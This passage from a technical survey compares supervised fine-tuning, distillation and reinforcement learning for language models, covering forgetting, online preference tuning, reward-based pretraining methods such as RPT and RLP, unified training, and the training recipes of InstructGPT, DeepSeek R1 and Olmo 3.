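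Failures matter more once training reuses old answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that failures in stored data can wreck a model. Removing them gives an objective with an upper limit, but training then pulls the model towards the policy that produced the data, which limits progress until the developers sample again. Failures also carry useful information. Jiang and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding correct ones, often matched or beat classical reinforcement learning.

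### Curated examples as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg also connect the two objectives over a whole training run. Write μ for the policy that produced the stored answers. Importance sampling expresses the expected reward of the current model π as an average over μ's answers:

J(θ) = average of [π(y)/μ(y)] · r(y), over y drawn from μ

Any positive number z is at least 1 + log z. Applying this to the ratio π/μ gives

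J(θ) ≥ average of r(y) · [1 + log π(y) − log μ(y)], over y drawn from μ

Only the term r(y) · log π(y) depends on the parameters. With rewards of 0 and 1, its average is the log-likelihood of the successful answers times a constant. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

When π equals μ, the bound equals the expected reward and has the same slope, which explains why the first step matches REINFORCE. The bound loosens as π moves away from μ. In the two-arm example, both quantities start at 0.75. The policy that SFT ends with has a bound of 0.79 and an expected reward of 0.83. For the policy that always pulls the right arm, the expected reward is 1 but the bound is minus infinity, because that policy gives the stored left-arm successes a probability of zero.

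Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each stored example by q(y)/μ(y), where q is a slightly older copy of the model being trained. As the model comes to favour the right arm, weight shifts from left-arm examples to right-arm ones, until the model always pulls right. These ratios can become extreme over a long text, so the method limits them.

Qin and Springenberg tested this on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 worked solutions. Ordinary SFT solved 17 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME (56.7%), and the weighted version solved 20 (66.7%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ordinary SFT scored 60.6% and the weighted version 64.1%. Another company's model had written the solutions and its probabilities weren't available, so Qin and Springenberg departed from the theory and used the starting model's probabilities instead. The results are evidence that the weights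 can help, but much weaker evidence that they help by tightening the bound.

Their experiments with simulated robots show when using a reward improves on imitating good examples. On recordings of an expert controlling a one-legged hopper, imitating the best tenth of the runs scored 111, against 105 for an offline reinforcement learning method called CQL. On recordings of a policy that was still learning, which mix good and bad runs, imitating the best tenth scored 79 and CQL scored 95. Adding quality scores and weights to imitation raised the result to 85. A reward has little to select among in expert recordings, whereas mixed recordings contain information about failures that plain filtering discards.

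### Two forms of distillation

In the loop described above, the model trains on its own outputs, whereas in distillation it trains on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, names distillation and training on a model's own solutions as the two main ways of building SFT datasets without costly human demonstrations.

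In the more common form, the teacher writes complete answers, developers may filter them, and the student trains on them with the SFT loss. This can work with little data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME before training on the 1,000 solutions and 56.7% afterwards. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%, and a student trained on 800,000 examples from it scored 72.6%, according to the comparison by Qin and Springenberg. The students differed in more than the number of examples, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much extra data helps.

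Distillation can also pass on behaviour learned from a reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, describes a method called RLDG, which trains a specialist policy for each task by reinforcement learning and then fine-tunes a general-purpose robot model on the specialists' runs. The general model is trained only to imitate, even though the specialists learned the skills it copies by optimising reward.

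A student that trains on finished answers has the weakness of behaviour cloning, because it sees only situations that the teacher got into. On-policy distillation has the student write the answer and the teacher assess each token. Writing q for the teacher's probabilities and y₍<t₎ for the tokens before position t, the loss is

L(θ) = average of Σ log[π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / q(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)], over outputs y drawn from the student

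The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, which makes this loss the reverse KL divergence KL(π ‖ q).

Suppose the student writes three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, while the teacher gives them 0.9, 0.01 and 0.8. The terms of the loss are then 0, 3.9 and 0, which shows that the second token is the mistake. A pass-or-fail reward can't show this. The teacher's feedback resembles the expert's labels in DAgger.

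On-policy distillation and RLHF with a KL penalty both minimise reverse KL to a target. In distillation, the target is a teacher model, whose probabilities for the student's text can be computed in a single pass, unlike those of RLHF's target, the ideal policy π*.

Developers can collect a teacher's finished answers once and reuse them to train many students, whereas on-policy distillation needs new text from the student and new scores from the teacher throughout training. It also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Reverse KL isn't always the better choice either, as the earlier experiment with unfamiliar news showed.

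In either form, a perfect student only equals its teacher. The essay *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* argues that imitation is useful for reaching a first success, but that surpassing the teacher requires learning from one's own attempts, because a model's strengths differ from those of the people it copies. A reward makes this possible because it can be high for an answer that the teacher would never have given.

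A small model's own solutions can be better training data for it than a stronger model's. RRV and colleagues compared solutions written by their 3-billion-parameter model with solutions from QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. The small model's solutions were more varied, scoring 13.81 against 10.95 on a standard measure of diversity, and they prepared the model better for later reinforcement learning. However, the researchers had prompted the small model to use particular problem-solving strategies, so the advantage may come from those prompts as much as from the source of the text.

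### Chu and colleagues on unfamiliar rules

The experiments so far mostly measure how well a model performs on the kind of task it trained for. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules between training and testing. In their card game, the model has to combine four cards arithmetically to reach 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions during training and had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the rule. Each task had a text-only version and a version with images.

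Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT so that it would answer in the right format. They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (PPO with a reward for correct outcomes). The table gives success rates in per cent under the rule the model had not trained on. For navigation, the success rate is the share of correct steps.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
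|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in every case, while SFT reduced it. The gains in the card game are small, though, and even the better model failed about six times in seven. The largest effect in the table is the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT, which is what one would expect if the model ignored the rule in the prompt and kept giving compass directions.

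Both methods trained the model on only one rule, so neither required it to keep reading the rule. The model could already navigate under the other rule, but SFT destroyed that ability while reinforcement learning improved it. "Memorises" and "generalises" therefore describe only part of the result, because much of the difference is in how much the model forgot.

The design doesn't isolate the cause, because the reinforcement learning runs differed from SFT in the source of the text, in the training signal, and in letting the model revise its answer over several turns with a verifier's comments in the prompt. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and filters the SFT examples to narrow the gap. It also notes that small models trained by SFT on a teacher's answers can outperform models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning.

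A robotics study described in *Physical AI* partly confirms the pattern. Reinforcement learning, especially with PPO, generalised better than SFT when the meaning of the task or the way of carrying it out changed. The two did about equally well when only the appearance of the scene changed, whereas Chu and colleagues had found an advantage for reinforcement learning with changes in appearance too.

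### Forgetting and distance from the base model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT because it keeps the model closer to the base model in KL divergence. A short calculation shows why training on a model's own successes should have this effect.

The model in the earlier example solves a problem by algebra in 40% of attempts and by trial and error in 10%. Among policies that always succeed, the one that keeps this 4:1 ratio has the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69. A policy that always uses trial and error has a KL of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3. If an expert solves the problem by a method the starting model uses once in 1,000 attempts, a model that learns to copy the expert exactly has a KL of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, although it succeeds no more often than the other two policies.

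Fine-tuning a model on its own filtered answers moves it toward the successful policy closest to its current one. REINFORCE may reach a slightly different policy, but it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. SFT on outside text trains the model to imitate that text, including differences in style and method that are unrelated to success.

A small KL on the training task doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities, because all tasks share the same parameters. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the parameters more directly. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks, either by SFT or with GRPO, and merged the copies in pairs by combining their parameter changes. If two sets of changes conflict, the merged model loses some of what each copy had learned. The table gives scores in per cent for a merging method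 called TIES, averaged over each copy's possible partners.

| Task | SFT, before merging | SFT, after | GRPO, before merging | GRPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Coding | 60.5 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |

After merging, models trained with GRPO lost less performance than the SFT models on four of the five tasks. Random parameter changes of the same size as those from merging did little damage to either kind of model. Changes in the direction of the other task did damage the SFT models, which suggests that the tasks conflict rather than that the models are generally fragile.

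Part of Ren and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning slows down as it succeeds. With rewards of 0 and 1 and the average reward as the baseline, the average size of the weight on ∇log π is 2p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It falls from 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% to about 0.02 at 99%. They say SFT, by contrast, applies updates of similar size even at convergence. This overstates the difference, because the SFT push on a token's logit also shrinks as the model becomes confident of the token. But where a text could reasonably continue in several ways, the model can't become certain of every token, so SFT keeps pushing it towards the particular wording in the data.

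### Why online training should add nothing to preference data

Preference tuning allows a more controlled comparison, because DPO and RLHF can use exactly the same human judgements. Online methods, which have a reward model judge new outputs, usually do better than DPO's training on stored pairs, although theory suggests that they shouldn't. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues investigate why in *All roads lead to likelihood*.

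One theoretical argument is that all the reward model's information about human preferences comes from the stored pairs. Using it to label new outputs adds no human judgement, and processing data can't create information about its source. The other argument is a theorem. The derivation of DPO shows that every policy is optimal for some reward. If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that correspond to the available policies, and if training finds the optimum at each stage, then fitting a reward and optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, because both methods maximise the likelihood of the same data.

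Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts, with models from the small open Pythia family. They used the DPO loss for both methods, so that any difference wouldn't come from the optimiser. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. The reward model had the same architecture as the policy except for its final layer, and both started from the same checkpoint and used the same preference data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version still won by a clear margin. Applying online training after ordinary DPO improved the model further, without any new human data.

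Several explanations failed to account for the gap. The two methods used the same number of training steps and the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. Generating pairs for nearly three times as many prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that having more samples makes the optimisation easier. The advantage of an extra online round also remained when all the preference data came from a single model. However, a separate reward model predicted people's choices on held-out pairs better than a policy used as a reward model did, even though both had trained on the same pairs.

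Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging an answer can be much easier than producing one. In their maze example, a judge can recognise a successful route by checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, whereas a policy must pick the right direction in every cell. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to learn the simple judge but not the complicated policy. Online training then derives a policy from the judge, which restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies.

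If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which made them easy to generate, and online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge would need to know that summary, and a policy that knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement. On the normal task, its advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points as the amount of preference data varied.

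These tests support the explanation but don't rule out others. Shortening summaries to two words also leaves less room for errors to accumulate and less variety to explore. The ROUGE-L reward is hard to learn from comparisons, so the online pairs may have failed to help because the reward model ranked them badly. The theory also assumes that the reward comes from a model fitted to existing data. Running a test suite on a new program produces new information, so the argument that sampling can't add anything doesn't apply to RLVR with such tests.

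### Reward or source of the data?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on the model's own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, but uses the same loss as SFT, so it helps to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Ren and colleagues included it when they measured how far training in mathematics moved a model's parameters. The distance was 6.5 for SFT on outside answers, 2.36 for SFT on the model's own correct answers and 0.78 for reinforcement learning.

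Changing the source therefore accounts for 4.14 of the total reduction of 5.72, or 72%. Proportionally, the two factors are about equal, since changing the source divides the distance by 2.8 and changing the objective divides it by a further 3.0. However, distance doesn't measure damage, and a model can also move less because it has learned less.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) compared two ways of using the same human-approved answers. SFT trained the model on them directly. In RLSR, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each was rewarded according to how similar in meaning it was to the approved answer. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions, was 21.01% after SFT, 26.34% after RLSR and 30.73% after SFT followed by RLSR.

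RLSR also did less damage to existing knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, SFT on one dataset lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 32.95% to 23.11%, while RLSR left it at 32.72%. But SFT sometimes led to larger gains. It raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.17% to 65.24% on the HumanEval coding benchmark, while RLSR with the same reward model reached 54.27%. The learning rate for SFT was 10 to 30 times higher than for RLSR, which could explain some of both effects.

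The evidence so far suggests that training on the model's own outputs is a major reason why reinforcement learning disturbs other abilities less. Learning from its own answers requires only small changes to the model's parameters, whereas learning from outside answers also requires it to adopt another writer's habits. But imitating its own unfiltered outputs leaves a model unchanged on average, so a check or a teacher has to supply the improvement. The ROUGE-L result suggests that new outputs are of little use when the method of judging them is unreliable.

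The gap Chu and colleagues found between SFT and reinforcement learning probably combines both effects. The collapse after SFT seems to come from fitting outside text that follows a single rule, while the gain after reinforcement learning needed a reward. Running rejection-sampling fine-tuning on their two tasks, with the same verifier and the same amount of training, would show how far training on the model's own text prevents the collapse without a policy gradient.

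## Using reward during pretraining and one loss for every stage

Pretraining is a training stage and imitation is an objective, so developers can use either without the other. They can reward a model during pretraining for predictions that match the corpus, or extend the imitative loss to the reinforcement learning stage. Researchers have tried both on models much smaller than the leading ones.

### The corpus as an answer key

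Patel's picture of next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes comes close to describing a method called RPT, though not ordinary pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) give a model the beginning of a text and have it reason in writing before it guesses what comes next. The model writes eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess. A guess earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the chains that led to correct guesses more likely. The method can use any text, without human labels.

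Despite its name, RPT began with an extensively trained model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek's R1. It was trained further on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, using a smaller model to filter out tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest remaining tokens, the starting model's top choice was right 20.4% of the time without reasoning, but only 1.4% when it reasoned first. RPT raised the accuracy with reasoning to 23.8%, about the same as a 32-billion-parameter model that predicts without reasoning.

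This accuracy takes a lot of compute. The main run made 1,000 updates with 256 positions each, so the model wrote about two million chains of reasoning to learn from roughly 256,000 tokens. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns from every position in a text in a single pass, without generating anything.

Dong and colleagues also tested RPT as preparation for RLVR, using 256 training problems and 200 test problems. RLVR raised accuracy from 56.3% to 58.3% in the model trained with RPT, and from 51.2% to 52.7% in the model without it. A third model, trained on the same corpus with the ordinary next-token loss, scored 10.7% before RLVR and 13.0% after it. Its scores were probably so low because it had already been trained to reason at length and was then trained to copy finished solutions, so it is a weak baseline for pretraining in general. The paper also claims a gain of about 22 points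 on MMLU-Pro, but that figure compares a model that reasons before answering to one that answers immediately. The gain is 2.2 points when both models reason.

### Rewarding useful thoughts

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. Their model writes a thought and then gives a probability to the true next token. A slowly updated copy of the model gives its own probability without seeing any thought. The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

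r = log p(true token | context, thought) − log p̄(true token | context)

If the copy gives the true token a probability of 20% and the thought raises this to 40%, the reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the thought instead lowers it from 20% to 10%, the reward is −0.69. Training changes only the probabilities of the thought's tokens and includes no ordinary next-token loss.

RPT and RLP reward different predictions. Take the prompt that the corpus continues with A 70% of the time and B 30%, and suppose the model gives each 50% without thinking. One thought changes the model's probabilities to 70/30 and another changes them to 99/1. RPT rewards guesses that match the next token, so the second thought gets a higher average reward (0.70 against 0.58). RLP rewards the reduction in cross-entropy, so the first thought gets a higher average reward (+0.08 against −0.70). RLP therefore has the same ideal result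 as imitation, probabilities that match the corpus, but reaches it through reward. Both methods still fail the test Sutton cares about, because the next token stays the same whatever the model guesses.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested RLP on three base models, using mathematics and science benchmarks. RLP raised the average score of the largest, Qwen3 14B, from 60.7% to 65.0%. For the other two, they compared RLP with continued next-token training and then gave all the models the same SFT and RLVR. The table shows the average scores for these two, in per cent.

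| Model | Stage | Continued pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Before SFT and RLVR | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | After | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | Before SFT and RLVR | 42.8 | 61.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | After | 65.3 | 68.1 |

The paper describes RLP's gains as compounding with later training, but its lead shrinks from 5.2 to 2.6 points on the small Qwen model and from 18.5 to 2.8 on the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Much of the early lead may come from habits that SFT and RLVR teach anyway, such as working through a problem before answering. The remaining lead matters, particularly for the Nemotron model, where RLP used 250 million tokens and the comparison model trained on about 200 billion more.

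Token counts understate the computation RLP needs, however, because it samples 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens for each position it trains on. To limit this computation, the experiments used only one random position per document. Even so, RLP on 170 million tokens took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion. The small model started with an average of 34.2%, which rose to 43.4% with RLP and 38.0% with ordinary training that used the same amount of computation. RLP needed long thoughts, and limiting them to 64 tokens reduced the average to 11.5%, far below the starting model's.

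RLP also beat RPT in tests on the small model, scoring 43.4% to RPT's 41.7% with equal input text and 42.9% to 35.7% with equal computation. Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran both methods themselves, using a base model that lacked the distilled reasoning ability RPT had relied on. A graded reward should help most with such a model, because it scores even a poor thought higher than a worse one.

### The case for starting with reward

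Both methods need a pretrained model that can already write coherent thoughts. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that imitative pretraining itself can teach a model habits that later reinforcement learning may not undo. Most text on the internet records the results of reasoning without the reasoning, so, they argue, a model can lower its loss by exploiting correlations between tokens. Their example of a better approach is AlphaZero, which trained without human games.

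They would first train a network by reinforcement learning on synthetic games and logic tasks, then adapt it to language. They would also store knowledge in an external memory and give the reasoning network only a short stretch of text at a time, so it should learn fewer accidental correlations.

Han and colleagues trained agents on a 9×9 Go board to separate the effect of human data from AlphaZero's other innovations. The agent that learned from reward alone won every game against one that only imitated the top 100 players. It also beat agents that had imitated first and then learned from reward with a KL penalty, winning 66% of games when the penalty coefficient was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5. The penalty thus accounts for at least part of the disadvantage of imitating first. Han and colleagues accept that both routes could reach the same policy with unlimited training and no penalty.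 They consider unpenalised reinforcement learning generally infeasible for language models because the text degenerates, but DAPO and Magistral both omit the penalty.

Their second experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and multiple-choice questions about perpendicular vectors. Reinforcement learning alone raised test accuracy from 89% to 93%. SFT followed by reinforcement learning lowered it to 80%, although accuracy on the training questions reached 100%. The SFT examples gave the answer without any working, and the model learned to answer directly, so the later reinforcement learning had no reasoning to improve. This is good evidence against fine-tuning on bare answers, but not against imitative pretraining, which both versions of the model had been through.

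The same difficulty affects their tests of unfamiliar programming languages. Given the full rules of a language with eight commands, GPT-4o wrote correct programs to print two-letter words in 2% to 13% of cases, and o1 in 64% to 71%. OpenAI trained o1, a 2024 model, with reinforcement learning for reasoning, so its lead supports using reward, but o1 had also learned from text first.

A model that never succeeds gets no signal from a pass-or-fail reward, and Han and colleagues concede that this rules out reinforcement learning from scratch on natural language. A random policy with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 64 trillion attempts, compared with once in a thousand for a vocabulary of ten symbols. They therefore propose starting with small synthetic vocabularies, but it is an open question whether the skills would then transfer to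 language. They are optimistic partly because training on code first helps language models, but models normally learn code by imitation too.

### Reinforcement learning as one more source of text

Song and colleagues keep the imitative loss and change only the text it applies to. Their October 2026 paper builds on MaxRL, whose update is equivalent to a maximum-likelihood step on the model's own correct answers. Reinforcement learning can then share a loss with the other stages:

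L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ w · log π(token | preceding text)

The sum runs over all tokens in a batch, w is a weight and T is the number of tokens outside the prompts. The stages differ in their text and in their values of w.

| Source | Prompt | Target text | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None | General corpus | 1 |
| Midtraining | None | Curated corpus | 1 |
| SFT | Instruction | Chosen answer | 1 on the answer, 0 on the prompt |
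| Reinforcement learning | Problem | The model's correct answers | 1/p̂ on correct answers, 0 on wrong answers and the prompt |

Here p̂ is the share of sampled answers that are correct. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 4, and if only one is correct, it gets a weight of 16.

Developers can then describe a whole training run by each source's share of the data at each moment. Conventional staged training is the special case in which all the data at any moment comes from one source. Song and colleagues' method, which they call unified training, lets the sources overlap. Plain REINFORCE also fits the scheme, with different weights.

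The correct answers can also come from an older copy of the model, so generation and training can run in parallel. In the runs that Song and colleagues inspected, the available answers came from copies 12 to 44 updates old. Training on such answers is still likelihood fitting, but it is no longer exactly MaxRL.

The common formula still uses the reward, which now determines the target text. Unlike a fixed corpus, the model's correct answers change with every update, and identifying them requires a check. "Imitation" here therefore includes imitating text that only a reward can select.

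### Puzzles from pretraining onwards

Song and colleagues first tested unified training from scratch on a model with 124 million parameters. The model trained on 20 billion tokens of general text and a midtraining corpus of 510 million tokens, which contained worked solutions to puzzles. Each puzzle gives clues such as "Zoe lives 3 floors above Ella", and the model must work out who lives on which floor. During reinforcement learning, the puzzles also included clues that combined operations found only separately in the corpus. For example, one clue might require finding the best friend of the person on the highest floor.

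The staged runs finished pretraining, trained on the puzzle corpus for one, two or four passes, and then used reinforcement learning alone. The unified runs mixed 133 million to 2.14 billion puzzle tokens, counting repeats, into roughly the last fifth of pretraining. They then added 4 to 64 worked solutions to each batch of 512 sampled answers.

The table compares three models before reinforcement learning. The staged model is the one of six staged versions that later reached the highest accuracy, and the unified model is the one with the most puzzle tokens. "New combinations" are puzzles with the combined clues.

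| | General text only | Staged | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar clue types, accuracy | 0% | 87.0% | 52.0% |
| New combinations, accuracy | 0% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Loss on held-out general text | 2.54 | 12.36 | 2.54 |
| Average on five general benchmarks | 42.4% | 35.1% | 42.0% |

The model trained without puzzle data solved nothing in 65,536 attempts on each test, so reinforcement learning on these puzzles would have had no correct solutions to reinforce. With the smallest amount of puzzle data, 133 million tokens, the model solved about one in 57 of the puzzles with new combinations at least once in 16 attempts. This illustrates the objection to starting with reward alone, and how training by imitation first can produce some correct solutions to reward.

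The staged model had almost completely forgotten general text. Its loss was 12.36, worse than the loss of about 10.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary of about 50,000 the same probability. The gentlest staged version kept its loss down to 4.14, but after reinforcement learning it solved only 12.2% of puzzles with new combinations, half as many as the best staged model. But a narrow puzzle corpus is a harsh test of staged training, because developers normally use more varied text for midtraining.

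After reinforcement learning, the best staged model solved 24.5% of puzzles with eight or nine people. In a longer run that included larger puzzles, it solved 16.9% of those with ten or eleven people and 5.6% of those with twelve, a size not used in training. The best unified models were more accurate on all three tests. However, they were picked from at least 25 mixtures, compared with six staged versions, and each result averages only two runs, so selection may explain some of their lead.

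On the two tests with familiar puzzle sizes, staged training had the highest accuracy at medium budgets of total computation, while unified training led at the smallest and at larger budgets. The paper is inconsistent about coverage (pass@16). Staged training is more efficient according to the main text, but unified training leads at small and large budgets according to an appendix. On puzzles with twelve people, unified training led on both accuracy and coverage at almost every budget.

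Performance before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to performance after it. The staged version that was best at new combinations beforehand rose from 2.1% to only 12.2%, while another rose from 1.9% to 24.5%. Similarly, RRV and colleagues found that training a model on its own solutions by several different methods gave lower single-answer accuracy than STaR before reinforcement learning, but a higher pass@64 afterwards on all six of their benchmarks. They suggest that a model with several likely continuations can shift probability between them during reinforcement learning, whereas one that puts nearly all its probability on a single continuation hardly changes.

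Mixing the data seems to matter more than using a single loss. Song and colleagues also tried averaging the puzzle loss and the reinforcement learning loss separately and adding them with a fixed coefficient. With the same data, this often did better than the shared loss on puzzles with ten or eleven people. But it needed more tuning because the best coefficient varied between runs. The shared loss did best overall on the other two tests. OpenAI had already combined the two kinds of loss in 2022, when it trained InstructGPT by adding a pretraining term to PPO.

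### Mathematics with a little midtraining text

The second set of experiments used a 760-million-parameter model that had completed pretraining and midtraining in the usual order, so the mixing began only with reinforcement learning, on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Between 0% and 5% of the tokens came from a varied corpus of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning. The staged model trained first on that corpus and then on the problems alone. All scores in the table except the loss are percentages, and accuracy and coverage are averages over two benchmarks in each subject.

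| | Before | Staged | 0% mixed in | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 12.2 | 24.2 | 24.8 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Mathematics, pass@32 | 57.7 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Coding, accuracy | 16.5 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 62.0 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| Change in loss on midtraining text | – | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

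Mixing in text made little difference to mathematics, but it prevented forgetting and greatly improved the science score. However, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone had raised coding accuracy by about four points, and adding as little as 0.5% midtraining text cancelled this gain. Starting at 2% text and falling to zero halfway through, which also averages 0.5%, recovered more than half of the gain, with a coding accuracy of 18.9%, but reduced the loss by less.

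A KL penalty towards the starting model didn't achieve the same combination. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting, but the strongest also substantially reduced mathematics performance. Unlike more text, which can teach the model something new, a penalty can only discourage it from moving away from its starting point.

The results also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With 2% of midtraining text, REINFORCE had higher accuracy in mathematics than MaxRL (24.8% against 24.0%) and forgot less, while MaxRL had higher pass@32 (69.6% against 67.7%). REINFORCE may forget less because it gives rare successes smaller weights than MaxRL does, which leaves the midtraining text with more influence on each update.

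Song and colleagues then trained five of the models on coding problems, with no midtraining text mixed in. The model trained with 5% midtraining text during the mathematics stage started well behind the staged model but finished ahead, scoring 25.0% against 22.9% on HumanEval+ and 32.7% against 29.8% on MBPP+, another coding benchmark. A similar reversal occurred when they trained on non-mathematical questions from the web. The coding comparison did not include the model with 0% mixed in, so the different training software could explain part of the lead. However, the gains mostly grew with the share of midtraining text, which suggests that the text itself helped.

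The coding test also shows that some separate stages remain, because a finished model still needs another round of training to learn a new task. Most runs used one reinforcement learning task at a time, and Song and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the mixture. A larger model learning many tasks at once could need a different mixture, since the tasks may improve at different rates and compete for the same parameters.

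## How current models combine the objectives

Song and colleagues mixed their sources of text in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Developers of large released models still train mostly in stages, but they now use the output of some stages in others. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training, including the data, for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which arranges the stages differently. Both recipes build on those of InstructGPT and DeepSeek's R1.

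### InstructGPT and its pretraining term

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established the order that many chat assistants later followed. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with chosen answers, fitted a reward model to people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO on about 31,000. In the main version, the last step maximised

J(θ) = RLHF objective with its KL penalty + γ · average of log π(z) over pretraining texts z

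The added term is the imitative loss with its sign reversed. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and the penalty's coefficient β to 0.02.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But without the pretraining term, RLHF made the models worse on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Adding the term reversed most of this decline and worked better than increasing β, which agrees with what Song and colleagues found four years later.

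The order of the training stages has changed less than their contents. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning objective omits both the KL penalty and the pretraining term. Automatic checks and judgements by other models have replaced much of the rating once done by humans.

### R1-Zero and R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek published two reasoning models built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using GRPO with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model's reasoning grew longer, although nobody had shown it examples of long reasoning during this stage. But its text was hard to read and often switched between languages.

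DeepSeek alternated the two objectives when training R1. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. It sampled from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples, so most of the text in this second stage of supervised fine-tuning came from a model that had already learned from reward. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

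R1-Zero showed that reinforcement learning can work without supervised fine-tuning when the base model already solves some of the problems. It is weaker evidence that the model had never imitated an AI system's reasoning, because web pages in the base model's training data, as DeepSeek later acknowledged, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Ettinger and colleagues note that most experiments of this kind start from models whose developers don't disclose the pretraining data. If that data included the test problems, accuracy can rise even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. They therefore released "RL-Zero" versions of Olmo 3, trained on problems they had screened against the pretraining and midtraining text. Experiments like these still use R1-Zero's approach, but Jiang and colleagues describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the usual sequence.

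### Olmo 3 from raw text to released model

The table covers the training of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the largest reasoning model in the family. The last column shows the reported number of days multiplied by the number of GPUs, the processors used for training.

| Stage | Data | Loss | Amount | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics | Next token | 5.5 trillion tokens | 40,700 |
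| Midtraining | Curated text, over half of it synthetic | Next token | Two runs of 100 billion tokens | 1,500 |
| Long-context extension | Long documents and midtraining text | Next token | 100 billion tokens | 1,000 |
| SFT | 2.25 million answers from other models | Next token | Two passes | 1,500 for four trial runs |
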